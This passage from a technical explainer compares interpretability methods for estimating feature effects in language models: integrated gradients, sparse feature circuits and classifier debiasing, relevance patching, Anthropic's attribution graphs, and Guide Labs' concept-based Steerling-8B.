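where f′ is its value on the contrasting prompt, or 0 if there is no such prompt. This is integrated gradients with ten steps. (The printed formula adds up the ten gradients without dividing by ten, which must be a slip.) To limit the number of passes, the method moves the features of one layer together, so for redundant features the scores can differ from real patching, as in the last column of the table above.

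Marks and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 30 prompts. Attribution patching was generally accurate but sometimes too low, especially in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did much better. They present the comparison as scatter plots and give no correlation, so we can't say how large the improvement was.

Marks and colleagues also score ε separately, as (ε′ − ε) times the gradient. When they differentiate with respect to the features, they hold ε constant. Otherwise, because ε is defined as x minus the reconstruction, a change in any feature would change the reconstruction and ε by opposite amounts. x would stay the same, and every feature would get a derivative of zero.

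The errors account for only 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, but when Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, the model's performance fell severely. A high score for an error means that something important happened there that the dictionary doesn't describe.

A circuit consists of the features and errors with scores above a threshold and the strongest connections between them. To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Fewer than 100 features and errors preserved most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half.

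A circuit small enough to read may preserve much less of the model's performance. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues interpreted a circuit of 86 nodes by hand. Some features detect whether the subject is singular, others detect the start of the relative clause, and others promote the matching verb form. This is a sensible way for a model to solve the task, but the circuit preserves only 21% of the model's performance.

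### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues then used the scores to repair a biased classifier. They had trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

Scoring the features with a baseline of zero gave a circuit of 67 features. The researchers looked at texts that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as a feature that responds to female-related words in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero. This step used no biographies that separated gender from profession.

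The table shows the results on test data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender accuracy" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
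| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed by their effect on gender accuracy | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed by their effect on gender accuracy | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The fourth and fifth rows had an advantage because the researchers used the balanced data to choose what to remove. Human judgement still did as well or better. Removing neurons worked poorly even with the balanced data, and the researchers couldn't interpret neurons well enough to try the manual version.

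Removing the features changed the classifier's behaviour in the intended way, which is stronger evidence for the scores than a plausible diagram. But this result supports the selected features as a group and provides little evidence for any single feature's score. The researchers had also introduced the gender shortcut themselves, and someone examining an unfamiliar classifier might not recognise an irrelevant feature so easily.

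### Relevance patching

Like attribution patching, relevance patching (RelP) uses the difference in activation, but it replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. The modified backward pass in *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats attention weights and the denominators of normalisation layers as constants. It also replaces the slope of a smooth nonlinearity φ with φ(z)/z, as in ε-LRP, and gives each factor of a product half the credit, as in AttnLRP. RelP needs the same number of passes as attribution patching.

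RelP was tested on eight models with 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives something to another. The model has to name the recipient, and the contrasting prompt swaps the two names. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, but its advantage on attention outputs was smaller.

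The figure of 0.006 is compatible with the good results of Kramár and colleagues, who patched single neurons and the parts of attention heads. Jafari and colleagues patched whole MLP outputs, which is a bigger change and makes a linear estimate less reliable. A few bad estimates can also sharply lower a Pearson correlation, and in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was particularly inaccurate for the first MLP.

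RelP performed about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps on Pythia-70M's sparse feature circuits. But like ε-LRP, it fails when a ReLU is inactive, so it would also give u1 a score of 0 in the second row of the first table.

Changing the direction of the patch can help. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent and specific such circuits are, also uses RelP, but it puts clean activations into the run on the contrasting prompt and computes the gradient there. In the same example, both features are 0 on the contrasting prompt, so the slope is 1, and the estimate for raising u1 to 1 is correct. But if u1 were 2 on the clean prompt, the estimate would be 2, although the output can't rise by more than 1. Patching in this direction also tests whether a feature is enough to restore the output, rather than whether it is necessary for the output.

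### Attribution graphs

The scores so far describe a feature's total effect on the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also score the steps in between. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and they avoid most of the trouble with gradients by building a version of the model in which the direct effects between features are linear:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles an SAE, but its features predict the outputs of the MLPs instead of reconstructing one activation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
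2. Run the original model on a prompt and replace its MLPs with the active features. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, add the difference as a constant, called an error node.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values for this prompt.

The resulting replacement model gives the same output as the original on this prompt. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that decides whether a feature becomes active. The input to feature t, before the threshold, is a plain sum:

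h(t) = Σ a(s) · w(s→t), summed over all earlier nodes s

where a(s) is the activation of an earlier feature and w(s→t) is the total weight of the linear routes from s to t. Error nodes and the vectors for the prompt's words contribute in the same way. Each term is an edge in the attribution graph. It is gradient times input again, and it is exact because this part of the replacement model is linear.

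Much of the model's output depends on the error nodes. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model led to the same next word as the original on only 50% of the test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features still had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. An error node has no incoming edges, so a user can't trace a path back past it.

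The graph can also omit causes without creating an error node, because it contains only active features. In the running example at (1, 1), the only hidden ReLU is inactive. If we treated that ReLU as a feature, the graph would attribute the output to the constant 1 and show no path from x1 or x2. Saturation would then appear as a missing node instead of a zero gradient.

Because the graph holds the attention patterns fixed, it also leaves out how words in the prompt change where the model attends. For example, the 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph connects "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and connects those features to one for saying "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends.

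A full graph can have millions of edges, so it is pruned. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.

### Testing the graphs by intervention

The replacement model could produce the right output in a different way from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. They usually set the features in a group to the negative of their normal values, a stronger change than removing them.

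For the sum 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, as the separate paths would suggest, and adding the remaining 9 to itself would also give a last digit of 8. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas adding the remaining 6 to itself would give 92. The graph could be used to predict which part of the answer would change, but not its new value.

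They also compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 across pairs of features. When they made the same changes in the replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

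These interventions kept the attention patterns at their original values, so they couldn't show the effects on attention that the graphs leave out. Letting the patterns change would have been a harder test, and closer to what happens when the prompt changes.

Cross-layer features can make a path shorter than the one in the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph leaves readers less to interpret, but if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" over several layers, the graph hides this.

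*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) made the method available for openly released models and described the graphs as "(partially)" showing a model's steps. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode.

### Logits built as sums of concepts

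Madsen and colleagues change the model's architecture instead of estimating effects in an existing model. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B with a concept module between the transformer and the final linear map. The module divides the prediction among known, named concepts; an unknown part that training leaves unlabelled; and a residual. Since the last step is linear, each token's logit is exactly the sum of their contributions.

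Suppose the logit of "nurse" is 3.8, with 2 from "medicine", 0.5 from "employment", 1 from the unknown part and 0.3 from the residual. Removing "medicine" while leaving the other parts alone lowers the logit to 1.8. This calculation doesn't use a gradient that could saturate, its only baseline is zero, and the sum includes any reconstruction error. A user can also steer the text by amplifying or suppressing a concept, and can know the immediate change in each logit in advance.

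The sum is exact only for the last step. It doesn't show how the transformer detected "medicine", or what would happen to "employment" if the prompt no longer mentioned a hospital. As with the remainder in MCD, most of the logit could come from the unnamed parts. Madsen and colleagues report that in larger models, more of the prediction comes through concepts and less through the residual.

This design also requires training a new model on data with concept labels. The company built a system that reduced hundreds of millions of free-form tags to more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text. The concept module contains 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, but those were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the gap may have little to do with the concepts.

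For more controlled evidence, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module across a thousandfold range of compute. They found a small penalty that stayed fixed as scale increased. These are the company's own measurements, and the largest model in the report has 8 billion parameters, so the penalty for a much larger model is a projection.

A concept's name can be wrong even when the contributions add up exactly. Swapping the names "medicine" and "employment" would change neither the contributions nor the total of 3.8. The names have meaning only because training pushes each concept to match labels in the data, and those labels come from another model that annotates whole chunks of text. Just as the CAV for CEOs picked up pinstripes, a "medicine" concept could learn to respond to the formal style of medical writing. The model is also trained to predict the text, so a concept's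 value may come to include information that helps with prediction but is unrelated to the concept's name.

Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts match their labels more closely as models grow. This is encouraging, but a user can't tell from it whether a particular label is correct. Prompts that separate the possible meanings would be a better test. If the label "medicine" is correct, the concept should activate on a casual message about a sore throat but not on a formal letter about a parking fine.
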